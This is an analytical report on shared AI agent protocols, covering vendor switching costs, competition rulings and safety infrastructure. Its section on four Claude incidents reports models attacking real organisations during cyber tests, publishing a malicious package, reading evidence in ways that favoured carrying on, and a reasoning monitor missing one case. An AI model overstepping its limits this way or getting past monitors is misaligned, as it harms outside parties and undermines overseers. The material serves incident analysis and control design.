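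| Work | Days without a shared protocol | Days with one |
|---|---|---|
| Tool connections | 600 | 52 |
| Memory and unfinished jobs | 30 | 30 |
| Tuned prompts | 40 | 40 |
| Permission rules and their approval | 60 | 60 |
| Staff training | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 332 |

The protocol removes 91% of the work on connections but only 62% of the total. Most of the rest is work that no tool protocol covers. The old assistant may have learned that "the sales report" means the version without salaries, and the new one starts without that knowledge. Prompts that suit one model can work badly with another. The security team has to approve the translated permission rules, and staff have to find out which requests the new assistant handles poorly.

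These costs affect prices even if the company never moves. At $800 a day, switching vendors costs $704,000 without the protocol and $265,600 with it. Over the life of a contract, the current vendor can charge about that much more than an equally good rival before the company would gain by leaving. A common format for limits that cut the work on permission rules from 60 days to 10 would save another $40,000. That saving is modest here but would be larger for a bank with a slow approval process.

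Marro and Torr cite research linking lower switching costs to more customer turnover and stronger competition, but note that some economists doubt this always holds. One reason is that a seller who expects to keep its customers may offer a big discount to win them and charge more later. If customers can leave easily, both the discount and the later mark-up may shrink.

The company can also keep its first vendor and add a second, which economists call multi-homing. With a shared protocol, connecting the second vendor's agents to the same tools takes 52 days instead of 600. The company can then move jobs between the two vendors as prices change, or keep the second as a backup.

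### Two models disappear for 19 days

In June 2026, many companies had reason to want a backup. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Lawfare describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

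About two weeks later, the department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. Both models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

A company with no alternative prepared could hardly have changed vendors in that time. In the invented example, the move would take ten people about 33 working days even with a shared protocol. But the order named only two models, so most customers could probably have switched to an older Claude model in the same harness and kept their connections, memory and permission rules. The withdrawal was therefore a better test of replacing a model than of replacing a vendor.

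There is little public evidence of how customers coped. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House in a letter to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Some may have found the substitutes inadequate, while others may have objected to the government's method. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. Neither the letter nor that concern shows how many customers switched, how much work stopped, or whether those who left came back. The operator of a gateway that carries traffic to several vendors' models could find out much of this by comparing requests before, during and after the 19 days.

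The episode does show that a shared tool protocol can't keep an agent working if its model disappears. Even 200 working connections are useless until another model is in place. A harness that accepts several makers' models lets a company replace a lost model quickly, whereas Claude Code is tightly coupled to Anthropic's models. A second American vendor gives only partial protection, because the same export laws could apply to its models. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't depend on the supplier to keep it available, but may have to accept a weaker model.

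### Where the profit moves

When a shared format makes one part of a product easy to copy, the price of that part tends to fall, but the customer doesn't necessarily keep the saving. Suppose a company pays $100 a year per worker for an assistant: $40 for the model, $30 for connectors, and $30 for hosting and support. A shared protocol then lets many firms build connectors, and competition pushes their price down to $5.

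The protocol saves the company $25 by making connectors more competitive. If several vendors sell equally good models and hosting, the company keeps that saving and pays $75. If only one model is good enough for the job, its maker can take some or all of the saving by raising its price from $40 to as much as $65, which would bring the company's total back to $100.

This helps explain why a company would give a protocol away. Each MCP server that another firm builds makes Claude more useful at little cost to Anthropic. Similarly, Kubernetes is free, and cloud companies charge for the computers it runs on.

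The products and services used alongside MCP include models, hosting, gateways, login services and monitoring, and they differ in how much competition they face. Gateways seem unlikely to earn lasting profits, because the Agentic AI Foundation hosts two open ones that anyone can copy. A leading model is much harder to copy. Hosting falls in between, since several large companies offer it but few new firms could match their data centres.

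Memory could become another scarce part. A vendor can support every open protocol and still store what its assistant has learned about a customer in a format that only its service can read. Marro and Torr warn that agents that free users from closed platforms could lock them into particular agent frameworks. The customer's best protection is to require export in a format that other services can read before signing, while the vendor still has to compete.

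### Finding a tool

A shared protocol lets an agent use thousands of tools but doesn't determine which one it picks. In most products today, a user or developer installs each tool in advance, and the harness puts every tool's description in the prompt. This stops working when there are too many descriptions to fit.

*ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) describes Agentic Resource Discovery, a proposed common way for agents to search for tools while they work. It is still a draft (version 0.91, 26 August 2026). Bu works at Google and Smith at Hugging Face.

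Under ARD, a publisher describes its tool or agent once on its own website, and search services index the description. It is written in JSON-LD, a data format that can link each label to a published definition. Suppose the email assistant needs an agent that can turn a spreadsheet into a PDF with charts. The harness sends that request to a search service, which returns suitable candidates, and the model needs to read only their descriptions. To choose candidates, the service can also use information that would take up too much room in a prompt, such as sample requests, the publisher's identity, compliance records and how often others use the tool.

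The order of the results then matters a great deal. If 50 document agents fit the request and the harness considers only the first three, the other 47 cannot get the job. Ranking by past use favours agents that are already popular, because each job they win improves their record. A cautious company has good reason to look for compliance records and a known publisher, but a large firm can supply these more easily than a new one.

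ARD is designed for a network of search services, and publishers keep their own descriptions, so no single company has to own the directory. A vendor unhappy with one service could build another from the same descriptions. However, the company that makes the harness can choose the default service, and many customers will never change it. If that company also sells tools, it has a reason to rank its own first.

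Web search offers a precedent. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that sets special rules for large platforms it calls gatekeepers. The fine didn't concern agents, and the same ranking rule would apply to a tool directory only if the DMA covered that service.

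Login services and hosted platforms can create bottlenecks in a similar way. If a file store accepts only agents that one identity provider recognises, that provider can charge for recognition or withhold it. A cloud company can host agents that use MCP and A2A while keeping their identities, memory and logs in its own systems. Its customers can connect to any tool they like, but would have to rebuild all three if they left.

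### Android and the default assistant

The company that controls a phone's operating system can give its own assistant abilities that no rival has. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices. On these devices, Google's assistant, Gemini, can answer a spoken wake word and act inside other apps, while assistants that users install themselves mostly cannot.

A decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to open 11 Android features to rivals, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. A rival assistant will be able to send an email through the user's preferred mail app. It will also be able to operate an app in a separate virtual window by imitating a person's actions on the screen, so it can order groceries from a shop that offers no connection for agents.

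Google must provide the features for free, including on other manufacturers' Android phones, and can't reserve them for the user's default assistant. When Google adds an ability to one of the features for itself, it must give rivals that ability at the same time. Google has until 1 August 2027 to comply, with an extra year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the decision is binding but is not a finding that Google broke the law, and that this procedure carries no fines.

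Google strongly opposes the decision. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that deep permissions for outside apps would bypass hardware safety guardrails and risk a security catastrophe. The worry is reasonable, since an assistant that can read the screen and press buttons could do serious harm in a banking app if a malicious message tricked it. But Gemini has those abilities too, so the argument is a better reason to set strict requirements for every assistant than to reserve the features for Google's own.

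The Commission partly accepted the security case. Google may limit five of the features, including screen automation, to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Google and independent bodies will certify the assistants. Applications open by 1 May 2027, and each assessment must finish within four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it gives Google power over its competitors. Google approves the certifying bodies, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. Assistants must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", a standard that is difficult to test objectively. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to leave the gatekeeper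 this kind of discretion.

The five restricted features are the ones a rival most needs, since they let an assistant read the user's context and act on it. A fairer check would require every assistant, including Gemini, to withstand a published set of attacks, in tests run by a body that Google doesn't appoint. The control standards could supply part of those tests.

### WhatsApp closes its doors and reopens them

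Meta's WhatsApp for Business interface lets companies connect their systems to WhatsApp so that, for example, a travel agent can answer customers there. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Luzia also used it. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on rival general-purpose assistants, and from 15 January 2026 its own assistant, Meta AI, was the only one left. In March it offered to readmit the others for a fee.

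On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms while it investigates whether the ban broke competition law (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

Meta objects that the order lets "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, subsidised by the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified keeping them out. The Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

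The cost argument deserves more weight than the other two. A chatbot may exchange hundreds of messages with one user, while an airline sends a single boarding pass, and somebody has to pay for the extra messages. A fee that matched the added cost would be reasonable. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, maintains that Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain and so kept them out. But as Chan notes, Ribera gave no details of the fee, so outsiders can't easily compare it with Meta's costs.

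*Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that authorities can more easily condemn a dominant company for withdrawing access than for never granting it. To condemn a first refusal, they generally have to show that rivals can't do without the access. A large platform might therefore keep an interface closed to outside agents in case it later wants to change the terms.

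The order may not last. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. In 2001 the court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health within months, and the Commission later withdrew it.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for a user. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and sued in November 2025 under US and California laws against hacking.

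In March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused that order and then cancelled it on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the court that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity "accessed" its computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's and the user enters Amazon using the assistant as a tool.

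Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, while the assistant acts on its own under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Judge Smith worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

Amazon also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, and that it created security risks. The court found the evidence for both claims weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said it had fixed any such risks. It says Amazon's motive is commercial, because a shopping agent ignores the advertisements and upselling that help the store make money, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User,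 Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon has sold its own AI agents since 2025.

Later in August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling sent the case back to the district court, which has not yet decided the merits.

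Judge Smith limited the decision to one meaning of "access" on the evidence in this case, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. It can also try to block them technically, which is where the dispute began. Perplexity chose not to have its browser send a label identifying when an AI agent was active, which Amazon could have used to block the agent.

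NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, so that a service can limit what the agent does and trace any damage back to it. A shop can use the same identifier to turn away a competitor's agent, which puts this safety measure in conflict with competition. Requiring agents to identify themselves without restricting how platforms respond would improve the records but also strengthen the platforms' control. Adding a duty to treat agents of similar risk alike, including the platform's own, would keep most of the safety benefit, though someone would still have to judge which agents were similar.

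### What the authorities fear

The Commission's main worry is acting too late. Ribera argues that a market can tip towards one company before an investigation ends, and that slow action in earlier digital markets let dominant firms become too entrenched to challenge. The WhatsApp and Android cases have moved fast for competition law but slowly for AI products. In the WhatsApp case, the order came almost five months after the ban took effect. In the Android case, the Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, and rivals may have to wait until August 2027 for most of the features.

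The existing rules also cover agents only partly. The Commission had to use general competition law against Meta because, as Steptoe explains, none of the DMA's listed duties covered an AI assistant's access to a business messaging interface. Both decisions concern established platforms (a phone system and a messaging service), not the ranking of tools in an agent directory or the export of an assistant's memory, where newer bottlenecks could form.

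In 2021, before current agents existed, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that limited interoperability helps established companies by keeping switching costs high and letting them control access to related services. This work, which Marro and Torr cite, supports the case for open connections between agents and tools, but it doesn't settle whether small or large firms would gain most from them.

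### Small entrants or large cloud companies

A shared protocol reduces integration work, which burdens small firms most. Suppose an agent vendor needs connectors to 1,000 tools, and each takes three days to build. That is three days of work per engineer at a firm with 1,000 engineers, but 300 days per engineer at a firm with ten, which would probably never enter the market. If the vendor can instead build a single MCP client in 60 days, the work falls to about half an hour per engineer at the large firm and six days at the small one. Small toolmakers also gain, because one MCP server can reach users of Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor.

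Large firms keep their other advantages. A start-up with a good MCP client still needs a strong model, a place on the user's phone, and customers who trust it with their mail. Certification brings back a fixed cost, which falls hardest on the smallest firms. Cloud companies can also profit from small firms' success by renting them the computers their agents run on.

In the access cases, the same order benefits both large AI companies and start-ups. OpenAI gains from free access to WhatsApp, as Meta argues, and so do start-ups, as Ribera argues. Ribera counts about 6,700 AI start-ups in Europe, but half the complainants in the case are American AI companies. A fee that rose with a company's size would favour small entrants more clearly than free access for all, though it would be harder to set.

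Tool hosting may already be becoming concentrated. In Wang and colleagues' sample, one domain accounted for more than half of the few servers that added the new version of MCP. This share doesn't measure profits, but it shows how a protocol that anyone can implement may still depend heavily on a few hosts.

Open protocols will most likely give small firms the most help in tools and specialised agents, such as an agent that only makes charts, and the least in general assistants, where models and default placement matter more. Researchers could test this prediction by measuring the share of paid agent work that goes to companies founded since MCP's launch, and how often customers with several vendors move work between them. Download counts and membership lists can't test it.

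## What a common layer could do for safety

The shared formats that make it easier for a company to change vendors could also make its agents safer, because its security team could set limits, read records and stop agents the same way for every vendor. Some of these benefits need only a shared specification, while others also need an organisation to run a service for everyone.

### How sharing could reduce harm

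Suppose a company applies the same 50 rules to agents from four vendors. Without a common format, its security team maintains 200 versions of the rules, and if 1% contain a mistake, two are wrong on average. With a shared specification, the team writes 50 rules, of which 0.5 are wrong on average. But each mistake now affects all four vendors' agents, so the expected number of faulty rules, counted once per vendor, is still two. The gain in safety comes from how the team uses the time it saves. If extra testing cuts the error rate to 0.25%, the expected number falls to 0.5.

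Comparable records would make failures easier to investigate. If the sales report reached an outsider, an investigator could follow the job through the email assistant and the document agent with one search instead of translating between two logs. A shared specification is enough for this too, if both companies keep the records and agree to share them.

To withdraw a misbehaving agent's access from many services at once, the services have to recognise the same identifier for the agent and accept the same revocation message. A specification can define both, but a shared operator, or several that cooperate, must send the message and keep the list of blocked agents. Companies also need to prepare, because they can't revoke a key that they don't know the agent has. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to catalogue an AI system's accounts,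 keys and delegation tokens before an incident, and to work out what they can isolate without stopping production.

A common format for incident reports would make it easier to notice the same fault at several companies, but someone would still have to collect and compare the reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous sharing of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from formal reports to a designated authority. The same basic fields could serve both, though a company would probably tell an authority more than it tells its competitors.

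Outside testers could write one list of forbidden actions and test every product that follows the specification against it. If the products also shared an implementation, testers would have less to do, but any flaw they missed would be in every product. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known outside evaluators. A common interface could help more established security firms take on that work, since they wouldn't have to learn each vendor's harness first.

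### The case for infrastructure outside the agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues make a broader version of this case in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They argue that training an agent to behave well is useful but does not determine how it will interact with other companies' agents and services. Road safety, in their analogy, depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. They use "agent infrastructure" to mean technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that attribute actions to agents and people, shape agents' interactions, and detect and remedy harm.

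An agent affects the world only through its interactions, so developers have a reason to add certain safeguards if services and other agents refuse to deal with agents that lack them. Web browsers put similar pressure on websites by flagging those without encrypted connections.

One proposal is to give agents a separate entrance to a service, called an agent channel. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, the service could close that entrance and keep serving people. Chan and colleagues warned that promoting such channels could be urgent, because agents might soon be able to use the same interfaces as people. Agents such as Perplexity's shopping assistant now use those interfaces, so services may have missed the easiest time to introduce a separate entrance.

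Another proposal is a standard way to undo an agent's actions. This could work for some actions, such as bank payments, but not for others, such as sending a sales report that the recipient has already read. Easy reversal could also make developers and users less careful, since someone else would bear the losses from their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance, with premiums or deductibles, as a partial remedy.

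Their analysis of adoption narrows the case for a common layer. An agent's identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it, but a company benefits from monitoring its agents, intervening and undoing mistakes even if few others do the same. Run-time limits can therefore provide much of their protection without a standard. Sharing matters most for identity and incident response, which involve several organisations.

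*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Chan and colleagues and agrees that such infrastructure is becoming more important. But it finds the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm less mature, and lists standardising protocols among the key challenges. The parts that would gain most from being shared are therefore among the least developed.

### Ten practices for incidents

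In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its practices can serve as a test of what a common layer would contribute, and the right-hand column below is an assessment of how much the layer could help with each one.

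| Practice | What a common layer could contribute |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and implement technical controls | Much: limits on tools and networks, and a standard way to stop an agent |
| 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Little: a severity scale and a form for reports from outsiders |
| 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Some: comparable records, but not the judgement of what is unexpected |
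| 4. Validate and secure monitors | Some: shared test cases |
| 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Much: a record format, though each company must keep the records |
| 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Much, if the agent's harness and the services it uses obey the layer |
| 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Some: a repeatable test of the agent's limits |
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Some: an identifier that connects the damage to the agent's operator |
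| 9. Notify government | A report format |
| 10. Share information publicly | A report format |

The first practice contains ten recommendations, and a common layer could directly supply four of them: minimal access to tools and data, a strict list of permitted network addresses, automatic enforcement of a written policy, and a fast way to block or terminate an agent. Others, such as finding every channel through which an agent could copy a model, depend on each company's own systems.

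A company could follow most of this list with its own tools. A common format is most useful where organisations have to share information with each other, as in the last three practices and in a recommendation to work with independent auditors.

The agencies' definitions also affect what a common report would contain. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions count as instructed. If hidden text in a file caused the email assistant to send the sales report to an outsider, a report format that covered only control incidents would therefore exclude the case. A better format would cover both kinds of incident and record the cause in a separate field.

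NIST, NSA and CISA also define near-misses as events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. A common layer could help find these because it would record every action it refuses. Most refusals would be routine, so someone would still have to pick out the near-misses.

### Four incidents with Claude

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards included in released versions, as is standard in such tests.

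One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. A third broke into unrelated systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. In the fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

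In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had revised that view after rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

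The agencies' definition of a control incident probably covers these cases, since it includes implicit limits and the document gives exploiting a misconfiguration as an example.

### Which controls would have helped

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the tests had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A second layer helps only if the same mistake doesn't disable both.

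| Control | How it could have helped | How it could have failed too |
|---|---|---|
| Connection test before each run | Reveals that the internet is reachable | Someone runs it in a different environment, or changes the settings afterwards |
| Separate network gateway with a list of permitted addresses | Blocks traffic to everything outside the exercise | The same team leaves it open, or traffic has another route |
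| Policy check before each tool call | Refuses actions against targets outside the exercise | Nobody has defined the targets, or a command doesn't reveal which address it will contact |
| Monitor that can end the run | Stops the agent when it leaves the exercise | The monitor also works from the false statement that there is no internet access |
| Common activity records | Make contact with outside addresses easier to find | They may omit network traffic, and they help mainly after the event |
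| Agent identifier and shared revocation | Let outside services trace and block the agent | The agent opens an ordinary account or uses someone else's credentials |

The connection test looks like the best of these because it checks whether the environment is isolated, which everyone had assumed. It is also easy to run and doesn't require an industry standard. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation.

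A common format could still have helped address the cause of the mistake. According to Anthropic, the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the evaluation partner. If both companies had used one machine-readable description of the test, with a list of permitted targets and a field for internet access, software could have compared it with the environment and blocked the run if the two didn't match. This would have worked only if the software tested the connection instead of relying on the field.

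A required list of targets would also have exposed a second gap, because none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. When researchers added clues that the attack on the real company was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Anthropic now advises testers to instruct the model, with wording such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that it has no access. Such an instruction remains correct even if the network settings are wrong.

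The January incident suggests that a dependable, standard way for a model to end a task or ask for help would also be useful. The policy proposals already let outside software stop an agent or consult a person, but the agent may be the first to find that a task is impossible.

Identifiers and revocation would probably have added little. The agent that published the package registered its own account and later used credentials that an affected system had leaked, so a service had no reason to connect the account or the credentials with Claude. Shared revocation works best for agents that use the access their operators gave them.

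When Anthropic tested its monitors against the incidents, new monitors that can block actions caught the behaviour reliably, and Claude Code's automatic classifiers would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But the designers of the new monitors already knew what had happened, so the results may overstate how well those monitors would catch a different failure. Another new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This is a good reason to include at least one check that depends only on the action and its destination.

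There is stronger evidence that faster reporting could help. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic began its own review two days later and found its first three incidents the day after that. If someone had detected and reported the January incident at the time, the evaluation partner that built all four tests might have fixed the later ones before they ran.

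Comparable records might also have made the review more complete. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. A standard field for outside network contact would have made this search simpler if the partner's environment had filled it in.

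The simple controls would not have stopped some related incidents. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so a connection test before the run might have passed. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and used it to take unauthorised actions. Limiting which targets it could act on would have been more relevant there than isolation.

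### Limits on actions and the model's aims

A common layer can block an action without changing the model's disposition to try it. The chance of harm depends on both:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(miss | attempt)

In Anthropic's simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If an outside check missed 10% of such attempts, harm would follow in about 8% of runs with Mythos 5 and about 3% with the newer models. Better training and better limits each reduce the share of runs that end in harm, so the objection is a reason to have both.

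The calculation is optimistic about the limits because it assumes only one attempt per run. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If an agent makes ten attempts and the check has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A capable agent may succeed more often by looking for the gap, and the agencies advise companies to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently. A common layer should therefore end or pause a run after serious refusals so that the agent can't keep trying.

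### Mistaking compliance for safety

A buyer may take compliance with a standard as proof that a product's agents are safe. Chan and colleagues cite a cautionary example from internet privacy. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made none of the checks it claimed to make. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from certification.

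The same could happen with agents. A product could implement every required interception point and come with rules that allow everything. Its certificate would be accurate, but a buyer could conclude from it only that limits were possible.

Certificates would mislead less if they stated a test result instead of a general judgement. For example, a certificate could say that a named version and configuration of a product blocked all 500 forbidden calls in a published test. If those calls were a random sample of the ones the agent might make, the true failure rate would probably be below about 0.6% (3/500, at 95% confidence). That estimate would not hold for an agent that searches for weaknesses, so the buyer would also want a test by people trying to break the limits. The company would have to repeat the connection test in its own environment, because certifying the harness would not have revealed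 the open network in the Claude incidents.

### Connections that spread faster than oversight

A safer layer can still increase total harm if it leads people to use many more agents. Suppose agents take 1 million actions a month and one in 10,000 causes harm, for a total of 100 harmful actions. If a common layer halves that rate but triples the number of actions, the total rises to 150.

In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) point out that each component that extends what an agent can do also gives attackers another way in. They argue that designers have to build in safety alongside capability, and that open networks of agents need shared protocols as well as ways to register agents, vet tools and govern the whole system. So far, these controls are much less developed than the protocols.

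Vendors may not have enough incentive to close this gap. Chan and colleagues expect demand for oversight tools because such tools make agents more usable, but note that a vendor might hesitate to let users limit activities it profits from, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements.

The best reply is to let agents connect to a service only if they are subject to controls. A file store, for example, could accept requests only through a gateway that enforces the customer's rules, so that any agent added would also come under those rules. This would slow adoption, and service providers that wanted more traffic would be tempted to drop the requirement. Without a requirement like this, though, a common layer could easily make agents more widespread before it made them safer.

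### Agents that developers keep outside

Standards for commercial products may not apply to the agents that AI companies use and test internally, which can be more capable than anything on sale. The Claude incidents happened in this gap. Anthropic had strengthened its monitoring of internal coding agents earlier in the year but says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

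Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices, and says it follows them internally. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These steps are sensible but depend on the company's own rules and contracts. The federal practices directly address internal training and testing but are voluntary.

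Chan and colleagues suggest that when no outside service monitors an agent, the people and other agents it affects could report incidents. The Claude cases are discouraging, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Independent auditors with access to internal records look more promising, and a common record format would make their work easier. Developers would still have to agree to give them access, or a law would have to require it.

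### Who may set and override the limits

Some limits have to come from a vendor, some from the company using the agent and some from the individual user. One way to combine them is to let the agent do only what all three allow:

P = P_vendor ∩ P_company ∩ P_user

Each party can then tighten the limits but cannot loosen anyone else's, so a vendor's update could not cancel the company's ban on emailing sales reports. The weakness is that each party can also stop the agent completely, and a vendor that did so could affect millions of users at once.

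Defaults matter too, because many users never change them, which is how Anthropic's August change to Claude Code had its effect. A standards body could have a similar influence without running anything. By default, the Agent Control Standard lets an action proceed when the policy service fails, so any company that leaves the setting alone inherits that choice. Vendors and standards bodies should therefore announce changes to safety defaults in advance, and existing customers should keep their old settings until they accept the new ones.

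Exceptions are sometimes necessary. Testers turn off safeguards to measure what a model can do, and doing so helped make the Claude incidents possible. An exception should specify the agent and the environment, expire automatically, and leave the network limits in place. Ideally, someone other than the requester should approve it.

Emergency shutdowns raise the opposite problem. Johnson reports that the federal guidance recommends setting policies on when to shut down a model or test, and involving executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. That works inside one company, but it is less clear who may stop an agent whose model, harness and tools come from three companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarification. Ordinary IT outages raise the same issue. In comments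 published by Security Magazine, the security consultant John Strand asks for clear rules on who may shut down network access and what protects the people who make that decision.

A shared operator that could suspend agents everywhere would need the strongest checks. A government could order it to disable a foreign company's agents, much as the US export order in June led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A competitor could file false incident reports to get a rival's agent blocked, and Chan and colleagues warn of a similar abuse. The operator should start with the smallest effective action, such as suspending one running copy, and require stronger evidence before it blocks a whole product. It should publish each order once it is safe to do so. A suspension should lapse after a few days unless a body independent of both the operator and the agent's competitors renews it. The agent's owner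 should be able to appeal to that body.

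## How a common layer could fail everywhere at once

An operator that can suspend agents everywhere could also stop them all by mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault makes many systems fail together because they share a part. A common autonomy layer would give agents from many vendors several shared parts, including a specification, code, registries and default settings.

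### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | How far it spreads | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the specification | The format for email rules has no field for blind-copied recipients | Every product that follows the specification | The standards body, then every vendor |
| Bug in widely used code | A shared policy engine treats some outside addresses as internal | Every product that includes the faulty version | The code's maintainers, then everyone who installed it |
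| Poisoned update or registry entry | An attacker publishes a malicious version of the mail connector | Everyone who installs it before the registry removes it | The registry can stop new installations, but each victim has to clean up |
| Outage at a shared operator | The hosted policy service stops answering | All the operator's customers at once | The operator |
| Bad default rule | Emails go out unchecked when the policy service is down | Every customer who left the setting alone | The vendor for new customers, and each existing customer |

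Some repairs reach everyone much faster than others. When an operator restarts its policy service, its customers' agents can recover without the customers doing anything. A corrected specification helps nobody until vendors change their products and customers install the new versions.

MCP's authorisation rules show how slow that can be. According to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), the protocol launched with no authorisation framework. The maintainers added one in March 2025 and have revised it three times since. A server from the protocol's first year probably still relies on assumptions that the specification has dropped.

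### A calculation with 100 deployments

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 organisations run agents. Let p be the chance that one organisation's layer fails in a given year, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures with a common cause. In the simplest model, a common cause makes all 100 layers fail, so the chance that they all fail together is β × p.

| | Separate layers | Common layer |
|---|---|---|
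| p | 1% | 0.5% |
| β | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Expected failures a year (100 × p) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 60% | 10% |
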